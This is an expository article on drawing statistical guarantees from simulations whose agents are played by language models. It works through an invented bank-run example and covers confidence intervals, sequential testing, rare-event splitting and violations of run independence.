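# Statistical Guarantees from Language-Model Simulations, and How Far They Hold in the Real World

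## Simulators driven by language models, and what one run shows

Agent-based models simulate markets, cities or epidemics using many separate actors, called agents, that each follow rules written by the researcher. The researcher runs the program to see what the agents produce together. In Schelling's classic model of segregation, agents from two groups sit on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours can sort the whole grid into blocks. Since about 2023, researchers have been replacing such rules with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that continue whatever text they receive. The agent becomes a written description of a person, a firm or a government office, and the model writes what the agent does next. The replacement can be very small. *Towards Agentic Agent-based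 Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to count one agent's similar neighbours in Schelling's model and leaves everything else unchanged.

A program of this sort can run many times, so an analyst can count the runs that ended badly and report, for example, with 95% confidence that the bad outcome occurs in at most 2% of runs. A bank supervisor could use such a figure, and so could the designers of "guaranteed safe" AI, who want to check an AI system against a model of the world before anyone relies on it. But the figure describes the program, and claiming that it also describes real depositors, voters or firms requires separate evidence.

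### How a run unfolds

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, is a good example because its developers wrote the procedure down as a series of random draws. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) splits a simulation into the agents and a "game master", which controls everything the agents do not. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant narrates the world and decides what the other players' characters manage to do. Researchers still use the library, for example to stage psychology experiments in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026).

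To create an agent, the experimenter supplies a few biographical facts and some traits, possibly randomised, and a language model expands them into a backstory and then into a list of formative memories at different ages. These go into the agent's long-term memory, along with everything the agent observes later. That record soon becomes too long for a prompt (the text that the model receives), so Concordia retrieves only part of it. It uses a scheme from *Generative Agents* (2023), a study that put 25 characters into a simulated small town. The scheme scores each memory by how recently the agent last used it, how important it is and how relevant it is to the present situation. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each simulated hour that the memory goes unused, so it halves in a little under six simulated days.

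Between the memory and the action stand "components", short texts that each cover one aspect of the agent: who she is, what she plans, how much money she has. Call the components at step $t$ together $z_t$. A formatting function $f^a$ joins them into a prompt that ends with a question, such as what Alice would do in the next hour, and the language model $p$ supplies the action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t))$$

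The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The question can be open, or it can require a yes-or-no answer or a number. To update component $i$, the program gives the model the current components and the memory $m_t$ and also draws a new text from it, $z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t))$. An experimenter can instead use ordinary code for the update.

What the agent has produced so far is only an attempt. The game master has a memory and components of its own, which describe the state of the world, and from these and the attempted action it generates an event statement $e_t$, a sentence or so on what actually happened:

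$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t)$$

Here $z_t$ stands for the game master's components. The event goes into the game master's memory, and another draw produces the observations for the agents that noticed it. Some quantities are too important to leave to the game master's narration. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these "grounded variables", and their standard example is money. A piece of Python code keeps each agent's balance, updates it after every relevant event and can stop an agent from spending more than it has.

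One step of the simulation goes through the agents in random order. For each agent, the game master updates its components, tells the agent what it can see, asks for an action, works out the resulting event and changes the grounded variables. The next agent then acts in a world that may already have changed. Because the order matters, the second version of the library lets the designer choose it. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes one engine in which all agents act at the same moment, as traders might when they submit orders to a market, another in which they take turns, and a third mode with no common clock. The designer can also configure the game master in this version, from one that tells the story freely to one tightly constrained by hard-coded rules.

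Some simulators have no game master. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) models the American bank failures of March 2023, using a language model to play the depositors and code to run the banks. In each round, a depositor's prompt lists her deposit, whether it is insured, her risk tolerance, the bank's cash and long-term assets, an index of the bank's default risk, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and some posts from her social network. The reply must contain "withdraw" or "stay", and the code treats an invalid reply as "stay". The bank then pays withdrawals from its cash and, when that runs out, sells long-term assets at a discount. The default index rises by 0.15 times the share who withdrew and falls by 0.01 times the share who stayed, so it rises by about two percentage points when a fifth of depositors withdraw. Every depositor sees the new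 value in the next round.

The prompt also tells the model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if her neighbours are worried or many people left last round, so part of the contagion comes from the instructions. This is a legitimate modelling choice, and a conventional simulation would have put the same thing in a formula, but it shows how much of a simulator lies outside the language model. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the rules of interaction, the scheduling of turns and the information agents start with can dominate the results.

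For this reason, "simulator" here means the whole program that produces runs: the language models and their versions, the prompts, the agent profiles, the rules and the software settings. A configuration is one fixed choice of all these parts, and changing any of them gives a different simulator. Rajan and Ruaño likewise say that their model, temperature and prompt template "define the behavioral mapping".

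### Why the next run comes out differently

A run is one complete simulated history. Running the same configuration again usually produces a different history, because a language model's text is generated partly by chance. For each next word, or piece of a word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates.

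Suppose the model reads a depositor's prompt and assigns a probability of 97% to "stay" and 3% to "withdraw". She withdraws in about three runs out of a hundred. In those runs, the next day's prompts report one more withdrawal, which slightly shifts the probabilities the model assigns. From then on, these runs differ from the others in the prompts the model reads as well as in the random draws.

There are other sources of chance. Concordia can randomise the traits behind the backstories and shuffles the order of turns. Rajan and Ruaño also draw the depositors' social network at random, and in any round each bank has a 10% chance of a random shock to its default index. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software should always take the likeliest candidate, removes much of the randomness from the language model, though perhaps not all of it. Blando and colleagues repeated their preliminary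 checks at temperature zero because they thought that the software might still introduce some variation. (As it turned out, the repeats that finished agreed with one another.)

Each draw nonetheless has a definite probability, given everything that came before it in the run. Multiplying these along a run gives the probability of that whole history:

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_k P(\text{draw}_k \mid \text{draw}_1, \dots, \text{draw}_{k-1})$$

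These probabilities sum to one over all the histories that the program could produce. A fixed configuration therefore defines a probability distribution over runs, provided that every run starts afresh and nothing in the program changes between runs. For all but the smallest simulators, this distribution is too complex to write down, but each run of the program draws a sample from it. Statistical model checking, the estimation or testing of a probability from sampled runs with a stated error and confidence, needs little more than the ability to draw these samples. The tool that Blando and colleagues used treats the simulator as a black box. It resets the program with a new seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws), advances it step by step and reads off the quantity of interest.

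The seed is the only thing a configuration must leave unspecified. Usage varies, and Rajan and Ruaño count 4,900 configurations because they include 20 seeds for each of 245 parameter combinations. Under the definition used here, there are 245 configurations.

A single run proves that a simulator can produce a particular history, but gives almost no information about how often it does so. Rajan and Ruaño report one run with language-model depositors in detail. In it, Silicon Valley Bank fails after losing 30% of its deposits, First Republic fails after losing 40%, and a regional bank loses 6% and survives, the same order as in 2023. Across 20 seeds at the same calibrated settings, First Republic failed in 17 runs (85%) and survived in three. Anyone who saw only one of those three would have concluded that the panic does not spread. (Rajan and Ruaño do not make clear whether the language model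 or a faster fixed rule chose the withdrawals in that series, so the 85% may come from a different simulator than the detailed run.) Li and Tao complain that much of the literature presents a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and seldom measures how much runs vary.

### The bank example

This example and its numbers are invented. A regulator wants to know what depositors might do after a mid-sized bank announces losses. Her simulator has a game master and 300 depositors, each played by a language model and given a profile and a memory. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the depositors hold the same amount and either leave it in the bank or withdraw all of it, and code tracks the balances. A run starts with the announcement and covers 30 simulated days, with one step per day. Each day, every depositor receives her observations and decides what to do with her money. The game master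 then determines what happens as a result, including who hears about a withdrawal, whether a rumour spreads, and what the bank's managers say in reply.

The regulator cares about one property, meaning a yes-or-no statement about a run that anyone can decide by the time the run ends. Her property is that depositors withdraw over 20% of deposits within the 30 days, which here means that at least 61 depositors leave. "Confidence in the bank collapses" would not be a property until somebody specified how to determine it from the record of a run.

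She runs the configuration 1,000 times, and 12 runs have the property. Her estimate is $\hat p = 12/1000$, or 1.2%.

If each depositor had a 10% chance of leaving during the month, independently of the others, about 30 would leave in a typical run, with a standard deviation of about five. At least 61 would leave in fewer than one run in a million. Seeing this in 12 runs in a thousand suggests that simulated depositors react to one another, or to something that reaches many of them at once, such as a clumsy statement that the game master invented for the bank. The figure therefore depends on how strongly the model responds to news of other people's withdrawals and on how freely the game master invents such news.

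The estimate involves two probabilities. The first is the simulator probability, $p_{\text{sim}}$, which is the share of runs that would have the property if this one configuration were run again and again without end. It is a fact about the program, and more runs bring the estimate closer to it. Statistical methods determine how many runs are enough. If $p_{\text{sim}}$ were 1.2%, a regulator who stopped after 50 runs would have a better than even chance of seeing no bank run.

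The real-world probability, $p_{\text{real}}$, is the chance of the same property in the situation that the program simulates. It is harder to define, because a given bank makes a given announcement only once, and its depositors then either withdraw a fifth of the money or don't. Unless stated otherwise, $p_{\text{real}}$ means the frequency of the property over a stated class of real cases, such as all announcements of comparable losses by banks of similar size and with a similar share of insured deposits. The choice of class affects the answer, and a narrow class may contain very few cases. Silicon Valley Bank lost about 24% of its deposits before the authorities seized it, according to Rajan and Ruaño, so any class that includes it has at least one case where the property held. A single case can neither refute nor confirm an estimate of 1.2%.

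The distance between the regulator's estimate and the world then splits into two parts:

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat p - p_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})}_{\text{simulator error}}$$

Sampling error comes from having finitely many runs. Simulator error, also called the simulation-to-reality gap, comes from differences between the simulator and the world. Suppose the simulator probability is 1.5%, but 6% of comparable real announcements lead to withdrawals on this scale. An estimate of 1.2% then has a sampling error of −0.3 percentage points and a simulator error of −4.5, so it is 4.8 points too low. A million more runs would nearly eliminate the sampling error but leave the simulator error unchanged. The two errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, in which case a larger sample can make the estimate less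 accurate.

The regulator knows neither $p_{\text{sim}}$ nor $p_{\text{real}}$. She has a program and a record of 1,000 runs, and the event occurred in 12 of them. The bank intends to make its announcement, and she needs to decide what she can conclude from that 1.2%.

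## Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking works with random samples like the regulator's 1,000 runs, 12 of which had the property. Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019) date the field to 2002 in *Statistical model checking*.

### Sampling instead of exhaustive search

Ordinary model checking is older than statistical model checking. The analyst describes a system mathematically, and a program works through every state the system can reach. If the description includes probabilities, the program computes the exact probability that the property holds, apart from numerical rounding. The regulator can't use this method because her simulation has too many states. Each of her 300 depositors has either left or stayed, which already gives $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and the depositors' memories and the game master's rumours multiply that number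 further.

Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, run the system as a simulation instead and test hypotheses about the probability. They accept that they cannot guarantee a correct answer, but they can keep the probability of an incorrect one below a chosen limit. The number of runs depends on that limit and on the precision the analyst wants. It does not depend on the number of states, so a simulator with 300 depositors needs no more runs than one with three. (Each run takes longer, of course.)

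Sampling requires every choice in the simulator to have a probability. *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for the model checker PRISM, warns that random runs are not well defined if a model leaves a choice open. In that case, PRISM picks among the open options with equal probability and displays a warning. The regulator has the same difficulty if she wants a result that holds whatever the bank's managers decide to announce. She can let the game master draw their decision at random, and her estimate will then describe that mixture of decisions. Alternatively, she can fix each decision in turn and estimate a separate probability for each.

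### Writing the property down

Legay and colleagues write properties in bounded linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operator $\mathrm{F}^{\le t}$ means "at some point within $t$ steps", and $\mathrm{G}^{\le t}$ means "at every point for $t$ steps". Let $w$ be the share of the original deposits that customers have withdrawn since the announcement. As one step is one day, the regulator's property is

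$$\varphi = \mathrm{F}^{\le 30}\,(w > 0.2)$$

The operators can also be nested. The formula $\mathrm{F}^{\le 30}(\text{rumour} \wedge \mathrm{F}^{\le 3}(w > 0.2))$ holds if a rumour is circulating at some point in the 30 days and withdrawals are above a fifth at most three days later. Checking this formula requires a run of 33 days, because the rumour might be circulating on day 30. It also requires a rule for what counts as a rumour. The simulator's code computes $w$ from the balances, but a person or another language model would have to read the transcript to find a rumour, and any mistakes in that reading would introduce errors into the count.

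The time limit makes it possible to decide from a finite run whether the property holds. Without it, a run in which few depositors have left so far would be inconclusive, since more might leave later. PRISM stops such runs after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided on any of them.

We can estimate the probability that a property holds, or only test whether that probability meets a threshold. In PRISM's notation, `P=? [ F<=30 "drained" ]` gives the probability that the bank reaches a state labelled "drained" within 30 steps, and `P<=0.02 [ F<=30 "drained" ]` is true if that probability is at most 2%. Testing the threshold can take far fewer runs than estimating the probability when the true value is far from 2%.

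### How many runs

Each run gives a 1 if it has the property and a 0 if not, and the estimate $\hat p$ is the average over $n$ runs. If the runs are independent, the estimate is unlikely to be far from the simulator probability $p_{\text{sim}}$. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the chance of overshooting by $\varepsilon$ or more satisfies

$$\Pr(\hat p - p_{\text{sim}} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

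and the same limit applies to undershooting. The bound usually goes by the name of Hoeffding, who later published a more general inequality. Together, the two errors have a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the tolerated error probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. An estimate within ±5 percentage points then takes 738 runs, and one within ±1 point takes 18,445. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs than narrowing the margin does. At 99% confidence, an estimate within ±5 points takes 1,060 runs.

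In the regulator's simulator, each of 300 depositors makes one decision a day for 30 days, so one run takes at least 9,000 calls to a language model and 18,445 runs take at least 166 million. Blando and colleagues found in their Schelling experiment that even a single agent that relies on a language model can slow a simulation considerably.

With only 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of ±4.3 points. The regulator's estimate of 1.2% becomes an interval from 0 to 5.5%, which does not support "at most 2%". This interval is much wider than necessary, and she can get a narrower one from the same runs.

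Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised. It consists of the values of $p_{\text{sim}}$ that the observed count does not make implausible. If the simulator probability were 2.1%, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain 12 or fewer occurrences only 2.5% of the time, so the interval ends there. At the other end, with a probability of 0.6%, 12 or more occurrences would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For $k$ occurrences in $n$ runs, the ends are

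$$\Big[\,B\big(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\big),\;\; B\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\big)\Big]$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. Most statistics packages compute it in one line.

The difference arises mainly because the spread of the estimate depends on the simulator probability $p$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which with 1,000 runs is 1.6 points if $p$ is 50% but only 0.34 points if $p$ is 1.2%. Hoeffding's margin does not depend on how many occurrences the analyst saw, so it has to be wide enough for every possible $p$, and it is somewhat wider than necessary even at 50%. The exact interval uses the count, and even in the worst case it needs 9,701 runs to reach ±1 point at 95% confidence, about half as many as Hoeffding's formula requires.

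A third interval, found in most introductory textbooks, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations. It assumes the estimate roughly follows a bell curve. The table gives all three intervals at 95% confidence.

| Occurrences in 1,000 runs | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4.3% | 0 to 0.4% | 0 to 0 |
| 12 | 0 to 5.5% | 0.6% to 2.1% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
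| 500 | 45.7% to 54.3% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

The textbook interval looks fine in the last row but is absurd in the top row, where its width is zero. If the simulator probability is 0.1%, then 37% of samples of 1,000 runs contain no occurrence, and in each of those the textbook interval excludes the true value. Its coverage, which is how often intervals built this way contain the true value, is therefore at most 63% rather than the stated 95%. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every possible true probability. The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson bounds are sound in this sense, unlike the textbook interval.

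The regulator's two-sided interval ends at 2.1%, slightly too high for the claim "at most 2%". But she doesn't need a lower limit, and if she decides before the experiment to report only an upper one, she can put the whole 5% of tolerated error on that side. The upper limit then drops to about 1.9%. Twelve is the highest count in 1,000 runs that would support the claim, since 13 would put the limit at about 2.1%.

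She was also rather lucky. If the simulator probability is 1.5%, as the example supposed, only about a quarter of 1,000-run samples contain 12 or fewer occurrences. She would have needed roughly 4,500 runs for an 80% chance of establishing the claim, even though it was true.

### Stopping early

An ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid if someone checks the results as they come in and stops once they are good enough, which people may want to do when runs are this expensive. Suppose that the simulator probability is very slightly above 2%, so that "at most 2%" is false. The regulator recomputes her one-sided 95% upper limit after every run and stops as soon as it falls to 2%. She can first stop after 149 runs, if none of them has the property, and the probability of that is about 5%, which is already all the error that a 95% limit allows. Otherwise, she can still stop at run 236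 if there has been only one occurrence, a little after run 310 if there have been two, and so on. By run 460, the probability that she has stopped and reported the false claim is about 12%, and it keeps rising with further runs.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is also unsound, even though the rule does not refer to the desired answer. Budde and colleagues explain that the interval's width is correlated with the estimate. When the event is rare, a sample that happens to contain few occurrences gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval, so the rule tends to stop on samples whose estimates are too low. Chow and Robbins, after whom the rule is usually named, proved that the coverage approaches the stated level as the target width shrinks towards zero. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues note in *PyDSMC* that the coverage may be much lower for any actual target width.

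The fault is common in published software. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. Of the ten that let the user set a precision when estimating a probability, only two used a sound method, and both calculated the number of runs from Hoeffding's inequality, which calls for more than are needed. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. Another is to work in two stages, using part of the tolerated error to get a rough estimate from a small sample and then calculating how many more runs are needed.

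For the threshold question, there is a test designed for looking after every run: Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which PRISM offers for this purpose. The analyst chooses a band around the threshold, the indifference region, within which she does not mind a wrong answer. Suppose the regulator takes 1% to 3% around her threshold of 2%. After $n$ runs with $k$ occurrences, she computes how much better the upper end $p_1$ explains the record than the lower end $p_0$:

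$$\Lambda_n = k \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Here each run with the property adds 1.10 to the total, and each run without it subtracts 0.0204. If she tolerates a 5% chance of error in either direction, she stops and answers "above 2%" when the total reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, or "below 2%" when it reaches −2.94. If the property never occurs, she stops after 145 runs. Each occurrence delays a "below 2%" answer by about 55 runs, and three occurrences in the first 20 runs are enough for "above 2%".

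The limits on error apply only outside the indifference region. If the simulator probability is 1.5%, the test wrongly answers "above" more than a fifth of the time. The opposite mistake matters more for a safety claim, and a simulator probability of 2.5% may well produce the answer "below 2%". At 5% error, that answer rules out only values of 3% or more. A regulator who wants to rule out everything above 2% has to set the upper end of the region at 2%. With a region from 1% to 2%, the shortest possible test takes 290 runs instead of 145.

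### When the event never happens

Sometimes none of the runs has the property. If its probability is $p$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{sim}} \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand runs without an occurrence therefore support an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability. A limit of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000 runs, also without an occurrence. Estimating a probability of that size requires even more runs, about a million for a standard deviation of a tenth of the true value.

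Importance splitting reduces the cost by breaking a rare event into stages that are less rare. Suppose the regulator wants the probability that customers withdraw over half of the deposits, which happened in none of her 1,000 runs. She sets levels at 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of deposits. She starts 1,000 runs and saves the complete state of the simulator whenever a run first passes 10%. Then she starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random draws, and sees how many pass 20%, and so on up to the last level. The estimate is the product of the shares that got through. If 8% of runs reach the lowest level and 15%, 10% and 8% get through the later ones, then

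$$\hat p = 0.08 \times 0.15 \times 0.10 \times 0.08 \approx 0.0001$$

She used 4,000 runs, most of which began partway through the month, to find an event with a probability of about one in ten thousand.

To do this, she must be able to stop the simulator on, say, day 11 and restart it exactly where it was. Besides the balances, which are easy to save, the saved state must include every depositor's memory and components, the game master's memory, and any undelivered messages. If a company hosts the language model and keeps part of a conversation on its own servers, she may be unable to copy that part. The restarted runs must also use new random draws, or they will all repeat the original.

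The levels also have to lie on the usual path to the event. Splitting helps if withdrawals build up over days, but if most collapses begin with the game master inventing a fraud, so that withdrawals jump from 2% to 60% overnight, the saved states at 10% and 20% are of little use, and the estimate can come out far too low in most attempts. Runs restarted from the same saved state also share a history, so the exact binomial interval does not apply to the final estimate. The regulator would have to repeat the whole splitting procedure several times independently and judge the error from how much the results vary.

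### Experience with economic models

Economists have applied statistical model checking mostly to agent-based models with ordinary rules. Researchers have often run such models too few times, even though they take little computation to run. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) cites a review by Secchi and Seri of 55 models published in management and organisation journals between 2010 and 2013. Most did not reach an acceptable statistical standard, chiefly because of too few runs.

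Vandin and colleagues extended MultiVeStA, the tool later used in the Schelling experiment, to help with this. The user chooses a quantity, a confidence level and a target width for the interval around the average, and the tool adds independent runs until the interval is that narrow. It does this separately for each point in time, so volatile periods get more runs. Because the runs are independent, a computer can do many at once. On a machine with 20 processor cores, this cut the analysis of a large macroeconomic model from 15 days to about 16 hours.

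The tool also uncovered a mistake that more runs would not have corrected. The creators of a prediction-market model had discarded too short an initial period when studying its long-run behaviour, so they got the number of surviving traders wrong. Vandin and colleagues could be sure of this because Bottazzi and Giachini had already worked out the model's long-run behaviour mathematically.

*Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin, 2025) shows that the number of runs needed can vary widely between periods of the same simulation. It analyses a model of the population of north-eastern Arizona between the years 800 and 1350. Earlier researchers had compared the model with the historical record using a single run, or the average of 15. MultiVeStA needed 20 runs in stable periods but up to 600 during rapid growth. When Pangallo and colleagues fitted the model's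 parameters to the record, they could not statistically distinguish between 14 parameter combinations, whereas an earlier study had reported one best set.

The most detailed recent example is the Island Model, in which Fagiolo and Dosi represented technological progress as a search across a grid. Each island is a technology. Twenty agents start on the central island, where they produce output as "miners". In the standard version, each miner has a 0.1 probability of leaving to explore at random in each step. Agents produce nothing while exploring. They may also learn of a more productive island and move there to imitate its miners. Islands further from the centre tend to be more productive.

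In *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) connected this model to MultiVeStA and tracked the logarithm of total output over 201 steps. They specified a 95% confidence interval of width 1 and ran the simulations in blocks of 30. Average log output levelled off at about 10.4 when they switched exploration off at step 50, and reached about 22.7 when exploration continued throughout. Across 11 exploration probabilities between 0 and 1, growth peaked at about 0.1, as Fagiolo and Dosi had found. Above that level, the production lost to exploration outweighs the gains from discoveries.

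They also changed other parameters and compared the resulting economies in pairs using Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. Six of the seven comparisons showed a significant difference at the final step. For instance, growth was higher when output rose more than proportionally with the number of miners on an island, and when news of productive islands travelled further. In the seventh, news already faded quickly with distance, and making it fade faster had no detectable effect.

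An interval of width 1 sounds tight, but it is on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means a factor of 2.7 in output. This is precise enough for the comparison with and without exploration, where the gap of 12.3 corresponds to a factor of over 200,000. It would be useless for a policy expected to raise output by 5%. For one parameter, the weight of an agent's past skills in a new discovery, only the values 0 and 0.1 gave intervals narrow enough to meet the target. At higher values the runs varied too much. (The model's default is 0.5.)

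Blando and colleagues describe their intervals as formal guarantees, which is too strong. According to the survey by Budde and colleagues, MultiVeStA's default is the Chow-Robbins rule, which stops when the interval is narrow enough and has unproven coverage. Log output also has no obvious upper limit, and for a quantity without known limits no method can guarantee the coverage of an interval for the average, because the sample may miss a rare run with an enormous value. Budde and colleagues demonstrated this on a small model where almost all of the average comes from an outcome that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. Most of the returns-to-scale estimates in the Island Model study rest on 30 runs. The stated 95% is therefore an approximation, though none of this casts much doubt on the large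 differences in the study.

The regulator's problem is easier in this respect because the property is yes-or-no. Each run counts as either 0 or 1, so no single run can dominate the average, and the exact interval holds for every possible simulator probability.

### Wording the certificate

A claim such as "there is at most a 2% chance of mass withdrawals, with 95% confidence" leaves out most of what makes it true. The regulator's certificate should read something like this:

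> Before the first run, the analyst fixed the simulator configuration C (language models and versions, prompts, agent profiles, rules and software settings), the property φ (customers withdraw over 20% of deposits within 30 simulated days), the number of runs (1,000) and the method (a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit at 95%). Twelve of the runs had the property. If the runs are independent draws from C, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the simulator probability of φ under C is at most 2%.

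The two percentages refer to different kinds of chance. The 2% concerns the random draws inside the simulator: if configuration C ran without end, at most 2% of its runs would have the property. The 95% concerns the sampling of the 1,000 runs. Let $U$ be the upper limit that the method produces from a sample. Then, whatever the value of $p_{\text{sim}}$,

$$\Pr_{\,1{,}000 \text{ runs from } C}\big(p_{\text{sim}} \le U\big) \ge 0.95$$

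If many analysts each drew 1,000 fresh runs from C and applied the same method, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a limit at or above the simulator probability $p_{\text{sim}}$. Because the limits would vary between analysts while $p_{\text{sim}}$ stayed fixed, the certificate does not mean "there is a 95% chance that $p_{\text{sim}}$ is below 2%". To say that, an analyst would first have to assign probabilities to the possible values of $p_{\text{sim}}$. Neither percentage is a frequency among real banks, so anyone who quotes the certificate has to keep the word "simulator" in it.

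## Checking that the runs meet the statistical assumptions

The regulator's certificate depends on the 1,000 runs being independent draws from one configuration. The exact binomial interval is valid only if every run has the same probability of showing the property and one run's outcome gives no information about another's. A simulator can violate either condition without producing an error message, and the formula will still give an upper limit of 1.9%.

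### Runs that share a population

Inventing backstories and memories for 300 depositors takes many calls to a language model. Suppose the regulator saved money by generating 20 populations of 300 depositors and running each one 50 times. Two runs with the same population contain the same people, such as an anxious pensioner with many friends, so they tend to have more similar outcomes than runs with different populations.

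The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. If $p_i$ is the probability of the property in population $i$, and $p$ is the average over all the populations that the simulator could generate, then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

Each run has $m-1$ partners from the same population, and each partner adds some covariance to the total. The variance of the estimate from $n$ runs becomes

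$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 50 runs per population it is 5.9, so 1,000 runs give about as much information as 170 independent ones. A rate of 1.2% in 170 runs is about two occurrences, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3.7%, so the regulator can no longer claim that the rate is at most 2%.

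For a rare event, a correlation of 0.1 means that the populations differ a great deal. For instance, about one population in nine might have an 11% chance of mass withdrawals while the others have none. The chance that all 20 populations have no risk is then roughly 10%. If that happens, the regulator sees no occurrence in 1,000 runs and reports a limit of 0.3%, which is too low. More runs on the same populations barely help, because they never provide more information than $20/0.1 = 200$ independent runs, however many she does.

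Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same effect in coding tests. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, five times each under two prompts. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74, because models mostly solved a problem either every time or never. An interval that treated a model's 495 attempts under one prompt as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because differences in difficulty within a fixed set are not sampling error. The regulator could similarly certify a result for her 20 populations only. The ordinary interval would then be, if anything, too cautious, but the certificate would cover only those 6,000 invented people.

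She can check for the problem by counting occurrences per population. If the runs were independent, the chance that any single population accounted for five or more of the 12 occurrences would be about 0.4%. But with so few occurrences she could easily miss a weaker correlation, so it is better to prevent correlation by generating a new population for every run. If that is impractical, 500 populations with two runs each are nearly as good, because at the same correlation they give about as much information as 900 independent runs.

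Runs can also affect one another when data from one run carries over into the next. *Statistical Model Checking of Python Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, 2025) connects MultiVeStA to Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models. The modeller has to write the function that resets the simulator between runs. If that function doesn't clear the list of rumours, for example, the next run starts with the rumours from the last one. Blando and colleagues describe a newer version that builds a fresh model for each run, which removes this risk for everything inside the model. A simulator with language models may also keep agents' memories in a separate database, which the program has to empty between runs. An event rate that rises or falls with the run number is a typical sign that data is carrying over.

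*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) lists independent draws among its safeguards for social scientists. Vandin points out that observations within one run are not independent, so each run counts as one draw. The regulator therefore has 1,000 observations, even though her runs contain 300,000 decisions to leave or stay by the end of the month.

### A simulator that changes between runs

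A provider that rents out a language model over the internet may change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Suppose the regulator's runs took four weeks, with one of the 12 occurrences in the first 500 runs and 11 in the last 500. If the probability had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would have a chance of about 0.6%, so it is more likely that something changed halfway through. Her 1.2% would then be the average rate of two simulators. She can still use only the second, which had 11 occurrences in 500 runs, giving an upper limit of 3.6%.

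Detecting such a change requires a record of when each run took place. Zhou and colleagues warn that drift in the provider's service would violate their assumption that attempts are independent. They say they could not have detected drift, because they sent requests in batches and did not know the order of processing. The regulator can log the date and the reported model version for every call. She can also send the same depositor's prompt many times each week and compare how often the answer is "withdraw". For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, she needs about 5,300 calls each week, fewer than the 9,000 in a single run.

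When a provider withdraws a model, nobody can repeat experiments that used it. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write efficient code for graphics chips, could not repeat its runs on several hosted models because they were no longer accessible. It instead measured the variation between runs on a different model, and acknowledges that the result does not directly estimate the variation in any of its main figures.

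A hosted model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Servers process requests from many customers together, and the grouping can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. Two words with almost equal probabilities may then swap places. Some models don't offer the setting. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for hardware design, notes that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, accept no fixed temperature. This variation does little harm to an estimated probability if it affects each run separately, since it is one more source of chance. However, it prevents an auditor from replaying a suspicious run exactly. Runs sent in the same hour may also be dependent if they share the same server conditions.

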